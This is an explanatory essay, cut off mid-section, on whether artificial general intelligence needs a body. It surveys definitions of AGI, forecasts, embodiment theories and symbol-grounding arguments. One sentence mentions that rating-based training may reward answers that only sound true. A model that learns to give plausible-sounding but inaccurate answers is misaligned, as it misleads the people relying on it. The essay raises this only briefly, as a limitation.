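# Does artificial general intelligence need a body? Humanoid robots and the embodiment argument

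## What does it mean to say that AGI needs a body?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a very wide range of tasks. Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts on its environment. Some researchers make the necessity claim, that AI cannot become general until it has a physical body. If they are right, capable robots are a bottleneck for AGI. The idea has also influenced governments, especially China's. Other researchers expect models that learn from text, images, code and digital tasks to become general first and to operate robots afterwards.

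The two camps often argue about different things, because "body" can mean anything from a web browser to a living organism, and "AGI needs a body" can mean several different claims.

### What models without a body learn from

Most of the argument is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text but are now trained in other ways too. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing and computer code. Current models also take in images, and often video and sound. People then compare the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. A later stage is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. The model gets a maths problem with a checkable answer, a broken program and a set of tests, or a browser and a task to do in it. It tries something, receives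 the result and tries again, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score.

A "model without a body" means one not built or trained mainly to control a robot. Such a model may still have processed a lot of video of people pouring water and climbing stairs, and may have spent much of its training using software that responded to its actions. An argument that applies to a program trained only on text may therefore not apply to this model.

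Some of the literature predates today's software agents. In *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) described the basic training of LLMs as "essentially static". They expected that "personal assistant" models might later become embodied agents of a kind, inside a world of symbols. Today's software agents partly fit that description without a robot, but most still do not keep learning after release, which was also part of the paper's criticism.

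### Grades of embodiment

The weakest grade is digital interaction, in which a model issues a command to a computer and gets a response. Next comes virtual embodiment, in which a model controls a simulated body in a simulated environment. The body has a position and a field of view, it bumps into walls, and a physics program calculates what happens when it pushes a box. A robot arm on a bench, with a camera above it, acts in the physical world, where objects slip, motors wear out and nobody can reset the scene exactly. A humanoid robot, with two arms and a torso on legs or sometimes wheels, handles real objects as the arm does, but it can also move around places built for people.

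Some theorists require more than any current robot can offer. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires an autonomous agent to be a self-maintaining system, one that continually produces and preserves its own organisation, as a living cell does. A humanoid that relies on a technician to replace its worn joints would not meet this requirement. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree, based on how much an agent's environment can alter its sensors, its means of acting or its way of choosing actions. By this measure, even an ordinary simulated learner is slightly embodied, because rewards change its behaviour. A simulated agent that must find a resource to keep its eyesight sharp is more embodied, and a living organism, which the world can injure in many ways, is the most embodied.

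Researchers who argue over whether AGI needs embodiment define the term differently, some more strictly than others. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines it as spatial presence in the physical world, which excludes simulated bodies. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) accepts sensorimotor engagement with a "physical or virtual environment". Paolo and colleagues count even an intelligent router in a telecommunications network, which senses traffic, learns from it and redirects it. A reader could therefore agree with Paolo and colleagues that AGI needs embodiment, and with Ma and Narayanan that it does not, without holding contradictory views about which machines will work.

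### Five claims under one name

Once the grade of body is clear, there is still the matter of what the body is for. Five answers are common.

1. **AGI includes physical work by definition.** A system that cannot cook, nurse or wire a house is not general, whatever else it can do.
2. **Meaning requires a body.** Words are about things only for a system that has dealt with those things through senses and limbs. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of symbol grounding.
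3. **Learning requires a body.** Some abilities that general intelligence needs, a sense of space for example, come only through bodily experience.
4. **Causal knowledge requires physical action.** Watching shows which events go together, and finding out which one produces the other takes a push on the physical world.
5. **AI progress requires robot labour.** Chip factories, power stations and laboratories need hands, and a shortage of robots would slow the work that leads to AGI.

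Any one of these could be true and the other four false. Suppose the definition of AGI includes physical work and nothing else on the list is true. A model might then learn everything from recordings and software, understand it, and be able to run a robot soon after someone connects one. It would need a body only to show that it meets the definition.

Suppose instead that only meaning requires a body. A system without one might still design drugs and manage companies without understanding, in a sense that matters to philosophers, any of the words it used. It would still qualify as AGI if AGI is defined by performance. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between the "simulated" general intelligence that LLMs may already show and "actual" general intelligence, to which embodiment may be the key.

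The claim about learning can also be true on its own. If a system could acquire a sense of space only by moving around, developers would have to give it a body for a while, perhaps a simulated one. The same system could still learn cause and effect by changing code and seeing what broke, and people might judge it only on desk work, including designing buildings.

AGI could require physical experiments to gain causal knowledge and still not need a body of its own, because a person could carry them out. For example, a model can ask a chemist to mix two liquids and report the colour. Ma and Narayanan imagine a similar arrangement, in which an LLM agent has free access to the internet and a cooperative human who does what it asks but contributes no ideas.

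The claim about labour is economic. It depends on whether there are enough electricians and construction workers to build the data centres, not on how minds or meaning work. It is also about how soon AGI arrives, whereas the claims about meaning and learning are about whether a system without a body could ever become AGI.

None of the five requires a humanoid. One model could do physical work through a pair of arms on a wheeled base, or through a dozen specialised machines. A laboratory experiment may need only a device that moves liquids between tubes. The usual evidence on meaning and learning comes from animals, and the examples in *NeuroAI and Beyond* include the octopus, whose body is very unlike a human's.

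The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus comes closest to arguing for the human shape. In *Mind Over Machine*, he argues that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours. This condition applies to human-like intelligence, but AGI as people usually define it may do human tasks in an unhuman way. A metal humanoid would also fall well short of the condition, because it would have no hunger and no childhood.

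### From Turing to Brooks

The choice between the two routes is as old as the field. In a 1948 report, the mathematician Alan Turing described a robot with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", controlled by a very large computer some distance away. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine but dropped it as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a brain "more or less without a body" could do, and suggested games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Much early AI research followed that list, though the report was not published until 1970.

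Two years later, Turing (1950) left the matter open. He wrote that one could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or buy a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and wanted both tried. He was not much concerned about legs and eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. However, Keller had hands, and her teacher's words reached her through touch. Her case is evidence against the need for any particular sense, but it leaves open whether a learner can do without a body altogether.

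In the 1960s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He added that a flexible artificial "central nervous system" would come long before flexible senses, hands and legs. People who deny that AGI needs a body still expect the mind to come first. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), his critique of AI, Dreyfus asked what would follow if the work of the nervous system depended on the limbs.

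Dreyfus's argument begins with pattern recognition, which he considered basic to all intelligent behaviour. People recognise a melody by anticipating the whole, which determines what each part is, rather than by checking off its notes. Similarly, someone who expects water but drinks milk tastes neither for a moment. Dreyfus held that this anticipation is a bodily skill, like a hand's readiness to move in the way needed to feel silk as silk, and that it carries over from one sense or limb to another. He argued that a digital computer cannot have this skill, even with wheels and mechanical hands, because it has to start from separate, definite details and build upwards. He allowed only that an artificial agent might succeed if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being.

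Dreyfus's argument is therefore hard to use in support of robots as a route to AGI, since today's robots run on digital computers. His evidence is also dated. His most striking example was speech. Recognisers of the period could distinguish only 20 to 100 sound patterns, and he wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that took dictation. Phones now take dictation using programs that learn from examples and use context, which suggests that he was right about the checklist methods of his day but wrong, for this task at least, about the need for a body. Contemporaries were already impatient with him. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

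Brooks gave the case for bodies an engineering programme. The standard robot of the time built an internal picture of its surroundings, planned, and then moved. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, replaced the central planner with many simple activities that ran in parallel, each with its own direct link to the world through perception and action. His mobile robots, which he called Creatures, operated in ordinary offices without supervision. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he named situatedness and embodiment as the cornerstones of the approach: a robot should deal with the world it stands in, and through a body. The Creatures were good evidence that competent movement can do without elaborate internal models. They were not evidence that reasoning needs movement, and the method has not so far led to machines that converse or prove theorems.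 (Brooks has since become, in 2025, a prominent critic of humanoid robots.)

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Rodney Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots*. He argued that even researchers who want complete agents in real environments don't need robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost far less. AI companies now use reinforcement learning on software tasks, which is close to what he had in mind.

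### The strong thesis today

The clearest modern statement of the claim that AGI needs a body is a short position essay by Tan and Jaiswal, two researchers at Singapore's science agency. They concede at the outset that many component abilities need no body, and that existing systems without one already supply "sufficient obvious counter-examples" of human-level intellectual skill. But they argue that AGI, as a capability of the whole system, cannot emerge without embodiment.

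Part of their case is definitional. They claim that general-purpose robots are what people most want from AGI, so AGI must be able to run them. They anticipate the objection that motor control belongs to robotics, while AGI is about planning and reasoning. They answer that the same logic would exclude vision and language, and that decades of rule-based AI showed how badly such abstractions oversimplify. They add that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, since a route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor will bear the load. That is true, but a planner can read the ceiling height and load limit off a drawing, so the example shows that a system needs information about the world without showing how it must get it.

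They also argue that language is a thin interpretation of reality. Any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, for example, ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. This argument has some force against models that only read, but less against models that can also take in a photograph of the banana. A child whose parent says the banana is fine also relies on other people's experience.

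Their last argument is about proof. No accepted test for AGI exists, and neither superhuman chess nor high marks across many exams has persuaded people that it has arrived. Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning researchers will remain unconvinced until an AI system has successfully controlled a robot for an extended period in live, uncontrolled conditions. They may well be right, but this is a forecast of what would convince people, and a system could be general for some time before anyone gave it a robot to demonstrate it with. The standard is also stricter than their own definition of embodiment, which a simulated body would satisfy.

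*NeuroAI and Beyond* hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that this does not follow. They argue that staying alive in a changing environment is a hard goal, but that goals in a rich enough digital world could be just as hard. The known examples also eat, sleep and grow up among others of their kind, so we cannot tell from them which of these shared features intelligence depends on.

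Ma and Narayanan's argument also has a weak point in its definition of intelligence. They define intelligence by four traits (motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes, and learning from experience) and treat physical intuition as unnecessary, but they admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also concede that AI will probably arise *first* from embodied systems, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build. Someone can therefore reject the claim that AGI needs a body and still expect robots to get there sooner.

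## Does the definition of AGI include physical work?

People define AGI differently, and they disagree about whether it includes physical work. No experiment can settle this, because it depends on what they choose the word to mean. The choice changes what people are predicting when they forecast AGI, and it affects whether a system already on sale could count.

### What the definitions require

Mark Gubrud, who coined the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, described systems that could "replace human brains" in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. He is quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects definitions of the term. A system could do a mine manager's thinking without doing any digging. But Gubrud's list also includes piloting an aeroplane, where it is hard to separate thinking from controlling a machine,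 and later definitions have the same problem.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This doesn't exclude physical work such as plumbing or nursing, but a system may not need to do it, because the definition requires only "most" work. If desk work makes up more than half of what the economy pays for, a system could meet the definition without doing any physical work. If one instead counts hours worked around the world, including in farming and construction, desk work alone might not be enough.

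In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and took this as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind when it defined AGI. This is weak evidence, since a company can drop robotics simply because it is slow and expensive.

One of Morris and colleagues' six principles for a good definition of AGI is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. They note that most earlier definitions also focus on non-physical tasks, and that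 robots seem to lag behind other AI. That lag is a good reason to score physical skill separately, but little reason to think physical skill is unrelated to intelligence.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They took ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each counts for 10% of a score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% and got nothing at all for storing long-term memories. Motor skills and touch are absent because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (Actuators are the motors and other parts that move a machine.)

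The trouble with this division is that much manual skill is mental. A beginner at the piano has much the same fingers as a concert pianist but less control of them. Hendrycks and colleagues still count a little of this skill, because their speed tests include reaction time and how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer.

Google DeepMind has since moved towards counting such control as cognitive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2023 paper, lists motor control, the ability "to control a body or robotic actuators", among the cognitive abilities that AGI should have. Motor control is a small entry, though, in a group that also covers producing text, speech and computer commands. The paper leaves open how to combine the entries into a score, so a system with no motor control might still beat the median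 person on the group as a whole by writing and talking well. It leaves touch and smell out of the detailed list, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour.

Other people have proposed tests that no system could pass from inside a data centre. In the coffee test, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested in 2010, a machine has to go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI in 2022, and one of them was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. (Marcus is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which requires no cooking.)

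A failure on the coffee test is hard to interpret. The machine may not have worked out that people tend to keep the filters near the coffee maker, or it may have known this but been unable to open the cupboard. A model that used a phone camera to talk a visitor through the job would show that it had the knowledge, but would still fail the test.

Turing's original test takes place in writing. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a stricter Total Turing Test, in which a machine must match everything a person can do with objects as well as with words, so that nobody could tell the two apart. He reasoned that we credit other people with minds because of what they do, and that people do much more than write. But his test concerns whether a machine has a mind, and he accepted that no test could guarantee that it does. People who use "AGI" to mean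 a level of performance don't require a machine to pass for human.

### What the choice does to a forecast

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, hosts two well-known questions about AGI. Only one of them requires a robot.

A user called Anthony opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) with four conditions, which appear under the question's older title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single software system must do all of the following:

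- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

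None of this requires a robot. The condition that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams is a separate problem, because if a model is trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes more.

The other question is about the "first general AI system", and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records most of its conditions as of March 2026. The system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, by following instructions written for people. It must also pass a two-hour test in which judges use text, images and sound to try to expose it as a machine, and average at least 90% on a broad exam of expert knowledge.

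The robot condition is easier to meet than it looks. It applies "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the system can use any suitable arms, and it needs only one successful demonstration. The robot can cost any amount. A system could therefore meet the condition years before robots did much paid assembly work.

The community's median forecasts have moved a lot within a year:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (no robot) | First general AI (robot) | Approximate gap |
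|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap is a poor measure of the delay that forecasters expect from robotics. It shrank between October 2025 and July 2026 partly because the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later, and news about robots can hardly have caused that change, since the weakly general AI question involves no robot. The forecasts are also very uncertain. In the October 2026 figures from Metaculus, the middle half of the distribution runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general system, so the ranges overlap by more than a year and a half.

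The questions also differ in ways unrelated to robots. The weaker question's conditions should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the general question's conditions need only be achievable by "at least some humans". The general question also has a much harder Turing test, which a system could fail just by knowing too much or answering too fast.

Metaculus' question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* comes closer to isolating robotic ability. In June 2026, its median forecast was August 2030, about two years before the July median for the first general system. This is weak evidence that forecasters did not expect robotic assembly to arrive last, since only 19 people had answered, compared with roughly 1,900 for the general question.

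In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that the general question's definition of AGI is too strict in one way and too lax in another. Because the definition includes robotics, meeting it could be harder than building an AI that does remote jobs. But it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually keen on AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political events) considered the same definition, and their median estimate was only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. They made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, but the results still show how much a predicted date can depend on who makes the forecast and when.

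Excluding physical work from the definition of AGI does not necessarily mean an earlier arrival date, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows. The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

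In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Since the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% times 50%). This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

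So the definition that doesn't require a robot produced a date about twenty years later than the one that does. The word "every", the cost limit and the need for a majority of the panel to agree probably explain some of the gap. The panel also consisted of different people, who answered several months before the latest Metaculus figures. They may have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

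FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change, uses a definition that also excludes physical work but is easier to meet. It requires AI to do *most* purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The choice between "most" and "every" may affect a forecast more than whether the definition includes physical work.

### Brockman's claim

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported a more guarded version of the claim, that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun and "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI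 model. Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected.

Part of his case was Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does. OpenAI said the model could lay out a circuit board, fill in a draft tax return and create an animated car transmission in design software. These examples count towards any definition based on cognitive work, but they do not meet the condition in Metaculus's general question, which is to assemble a physical model car.

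OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most" economically valuable work, so whether the definition includes physical work depends on how one counts "most". Forlini recalled the definition as covering *all* economically valuable work, which would exclude any system that couldn't also do physical jobs such as fitting a boiler.

Other objections have nothing to do with the body. Axios cautioned that it was unclear how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. Someone using Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would ask whether Astra can store lasting memories, which GPT-5 could not. Seeing Astra fold laundry would not persuade people who reject Brockman's claim for either of these reasons, but it might persuade those who reject it because Astra cannot do a nurse's job.

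### Is the necessity claim only about words?

Including physical work in the definition doesn't automatically mean that AGI needs a body. A system might need one only for the demonstration, much as a driving test requires a car even if the candidate learned everything in a simulator. If a model received its first pair of arms in the morning and went on to build the Ferrari, that would disprove the claim that AGI needs a body, even under this definition.

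This limits what Tan and Jaiswal can conclude from their definitional argument. Even if AGI must be able to run robots, how much a model without a body still has to learn when it gets one is a factual question. Robots may only be a final test of abilities the model already has, or they may hold up progress toward AGI because the model still has to learn most of what matters.

One way to test a dispute over a definition is to stop using the word and see whether the two sides still predict different things. Tan and Jaiswal, who hold that AGI needs a body, and Ma and Narayanan, who deny it, can agree that a system without machinery cannot lay bricks and that existing systems do some hard intellectual work without a body. If they disagreed only about whether to call such a system AGI, the dispute would be about wording. It could still cause practical problems, for instance if a government mistook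 a forecast about office work for one about factory work. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that most tasks in which robots handle or assemble objects remain largely in the lab.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a system needs a body to do desk work. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition, but they allow that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. If so, a model without a body would be limited even in work that involves no movement. For example, it might keep misjudging whether a mechanism in a drawing would jam, however much text and video it had learned from. Researchers can test this by fixing a list of non-physical tasks and comparing systems that learned with and without bodies.

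Even if such a limit exists, it would not rule out AGI under every definition. A system that failed at a few kinds of engineering could still be a Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition, which requires good performance on most cognitive tasks. It would probably not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including engineering.

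## Can words have meaning for a system without a body?

A model without a body might do badly even at desk work because it does not know what its words mean. As a case for the claim that AGI needs a body, the argument runs like this:

1. A model that learns from text learns only how symbols go together with other symbols.
2. A symbol means something to a system only if the system can connect it to something that is not a symbol.
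3. Only a body that senses and acts can supply this connection.
4. Therefore a model without a body does not understand its words.
5. A system that does not understand its words cannot match people across a very wide range of tasks.
6. Therefore AGI needs a body.

Philosophers have mostly debated the first three steps, which concern where meaning comes from. The fifth step matters more for forecasts of AGI, because without it the argument has no consequences for what a machine can do.

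### The Chinese Room and the robot reply

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer using stored information about restaurants, and some AI researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

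The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, answered with a thought experiment. He reads English but no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing and rules in English for which shapes to send back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and some questions, and the shapes he returns are answers. Even if the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

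Some people at Yale replied that the program needed a robot. They argued that a computer would have genuine understanding if it sat inside a machine with a television camera, arms and legs that walked about and hammered nails. Many people who think AGI needs a body would still say something similar. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. The robot only gives him more symbols to handle and more rules to follow. He added that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols, since they also require causal contact with the world.

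In his answer, Searle assumes that if the man inside the robot understands nothing, the robot doesn't either. But a person understands what she sees even though the nerve cells in the visual part of her brain receive only pulses and cannot detect that those pulses began at an eye. Searle had heard a similar objection from Berkeley, that the man is only one part of a system and the whole system understands Chinese. He replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

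It is hard to know how much to trust this intuition. A man doing one calculation per second would need several thousand years to produce a single word from a model with a hundred billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process would understand.

Even if Searle is right, his argument does not support building robots. He held that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain's biology, and he left open whether some other chemistry could have the same powers. On his view, a humanoid running a program understands no more than a chatbot does.

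### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad, who proposed the Total Turing Test, accepted Searle's conclusion about symbols but thought that senses could help. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, instead of depending on the people who read them.

Harnad's example is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who looks up an unknown word finds only more unknown words, and never learns what any of them means. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very difficult but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a language they already had and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese this way as a *first* language. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, a claim that three decades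 later seems to apply to LLMs.

Harnad's solution is to build word meanings up from the senses. To learn "horse", a system first needs copies of the shapes that horses cast on its eye or camera, so that it can judge whether two animals look alike. These copies aren't enough to identify horses, because horses, mules and donkeys shade into one another, so the system must also learn which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse them with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples paired with names. Once the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees.

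In this scheme, a system needs direct contact with the world only for a basic vocabulary, which then grounds the other words. The scheme relies more on vision than on movement. Harnad set motor skills aside in the paper, although he expected them to be no less important. A model that learns from captioned photographs seems to do much of what he described.

Harnad apparently disagrees. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that he argued in 2024 that training on images merely replaces the Chinese dictionary with one that pairs Chinese words with pictures, which reach the model as statistical codes. But a robot's camera also delivers numbers, so if the objection applies to photographs, it also applies to robots that only look. Someone who thinks a body is necessary would have to say that the important difference is being able to approach the horse, touch it and see what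 it does.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. Intentions are about things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text alone would be enough to learn the relation.

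They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Bender and Koller expect the octopus to manage small talk. It has more trouble when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. A may still accept the reply "Cool idea, great job!", because she assumes the words have meaning and supplies it herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They argue that the octopus can't give her any useful help.

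Unlike the Chinese Room, this story leads to predictions about performance. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear, run to the store and later give the bear all the sticks. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of five attempts produced eight. They thought this sum was beyond any model that learns only by predicting text.

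The prediction about sums failed the same year. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears.

Bender and Koller had considered the objection that a model might succeed with enough text. They replied that people constantly think of new things to say, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a network may find rules that work for new cases, just as someone who learns how to add doesn't need to memorise every sum. The octopus also had very little text to learn from, whereas an LLM has been trained on survival guides, physics textbooks and many descriptions of coconuts. This training does not put it in contact with a coconut, so it may still lack meaning as Bender and Koller define it. But the way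 ropes stretch and catapults fail affects what people write about them, and a learner could use the resulting patterns in the text to give good advice.

A second reply is that Bender and Koller's argument no longer covers the systems people use. They define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict text. In one of their examples, a model sees all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never sees what any of them does. They argue that it could not learn to run a program. They concede that the code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have partial grounding. Developers now let models run code and learn from the results, which provides this kind of grounding directly.

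Bender and Koller also accept that photographs could teach a model some aspects of meaning. So they support the first two steps of the argument, but they don't claim that only a body can connect words to things. Their evidence from children is mostly about learning words through interaction with other people. For example, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen.

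### Thinking without senses

Some philosophers deny that a thinker needs senses, let alone limbs. In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness hosted a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding to think and understand. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that they do. The philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued that they don't.

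In *Does thought require sensory grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. It could do mathematics and logic, think about itself, and form hypotheses about whether there is a world outside it. If such a being is possible, a system's lack of senses doesn't show that it cannot think.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, propose that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Aunt", for instance, gets much of its meaning from its links to "sister", "parent" and "child", and a system could have those links without ever meeting an aunt. Chalmers also bases a pure thinker's concepts on the inferences it draws, but he makes the stronger claim that its thoughts can be true or false. If it supposes that something exists outside it,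 the supposition is correct or incorrect depending on whether anything does.

He acknowledges that philosophers called strong externalists may reject this. They hold that a thought can be about water, for example, only if the thinker has the right causal connection to water, which a pure thinker lacks.

Chalmers also accepts significant limits on thought without senses. A pure thinker couldn't fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, though it might understand them in part, as people blind from birth understand much about colour. He rebuts one argument that LLMs can't think, but doesn't claim that they do. His case is about what is possible in principle, so it gives little guidance on whether training on text would ever produce a pure thinker. Answering that question requires looking at how particular models learn.

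### How a model's words might refer

Harnad aimed the symbol grounding problem at programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and he did not think that neural networks faced it in the same way. An LLM is a neural network, but it learns from symbols. It converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with these vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors could be about anything.

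They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects an internal state to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to other concepts or words.
- Communicative grounding is the shared understanding that two speakers build up in conversation.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a database.

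They argue that the problem of meaning is about reference, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A robot could have cameras and motors and still have internal states that refer to nothing. A model without a body could acquire reference through its history. People who deal with the world write texts, so patterns in those texts carry information about it. When people reward a model for accurate answers, training favours internal states that track how things are. Ma and Narayanan summarise the result as a consistent, causal link between a model's internal states and things beyond language.

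This contact is very indirect. The people who rate answers can be wrong, and training may then reward answers that only sound true. But much human knowledge is indirect too. Most people have never knowingly seen Neptune, yet they can use its name to refer to it. Harnad could reply that they understand "planet" and "blue" through things they have seen, and that "Neptune" gets its meaning from words like these, just as "zebra" does, while a text-only model has no words learned this way to build on. The dispute is then over whether some of a system's words must connect directly to things, or whether all of them can connect indirectly. It affects fewer systems than it used to, since current models also take in images.

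### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground words. They argue that intelligence needs grounding from somewhere, but that it doesn't have to come from a body. Their argument starts from the four traits by which they define intelligence:

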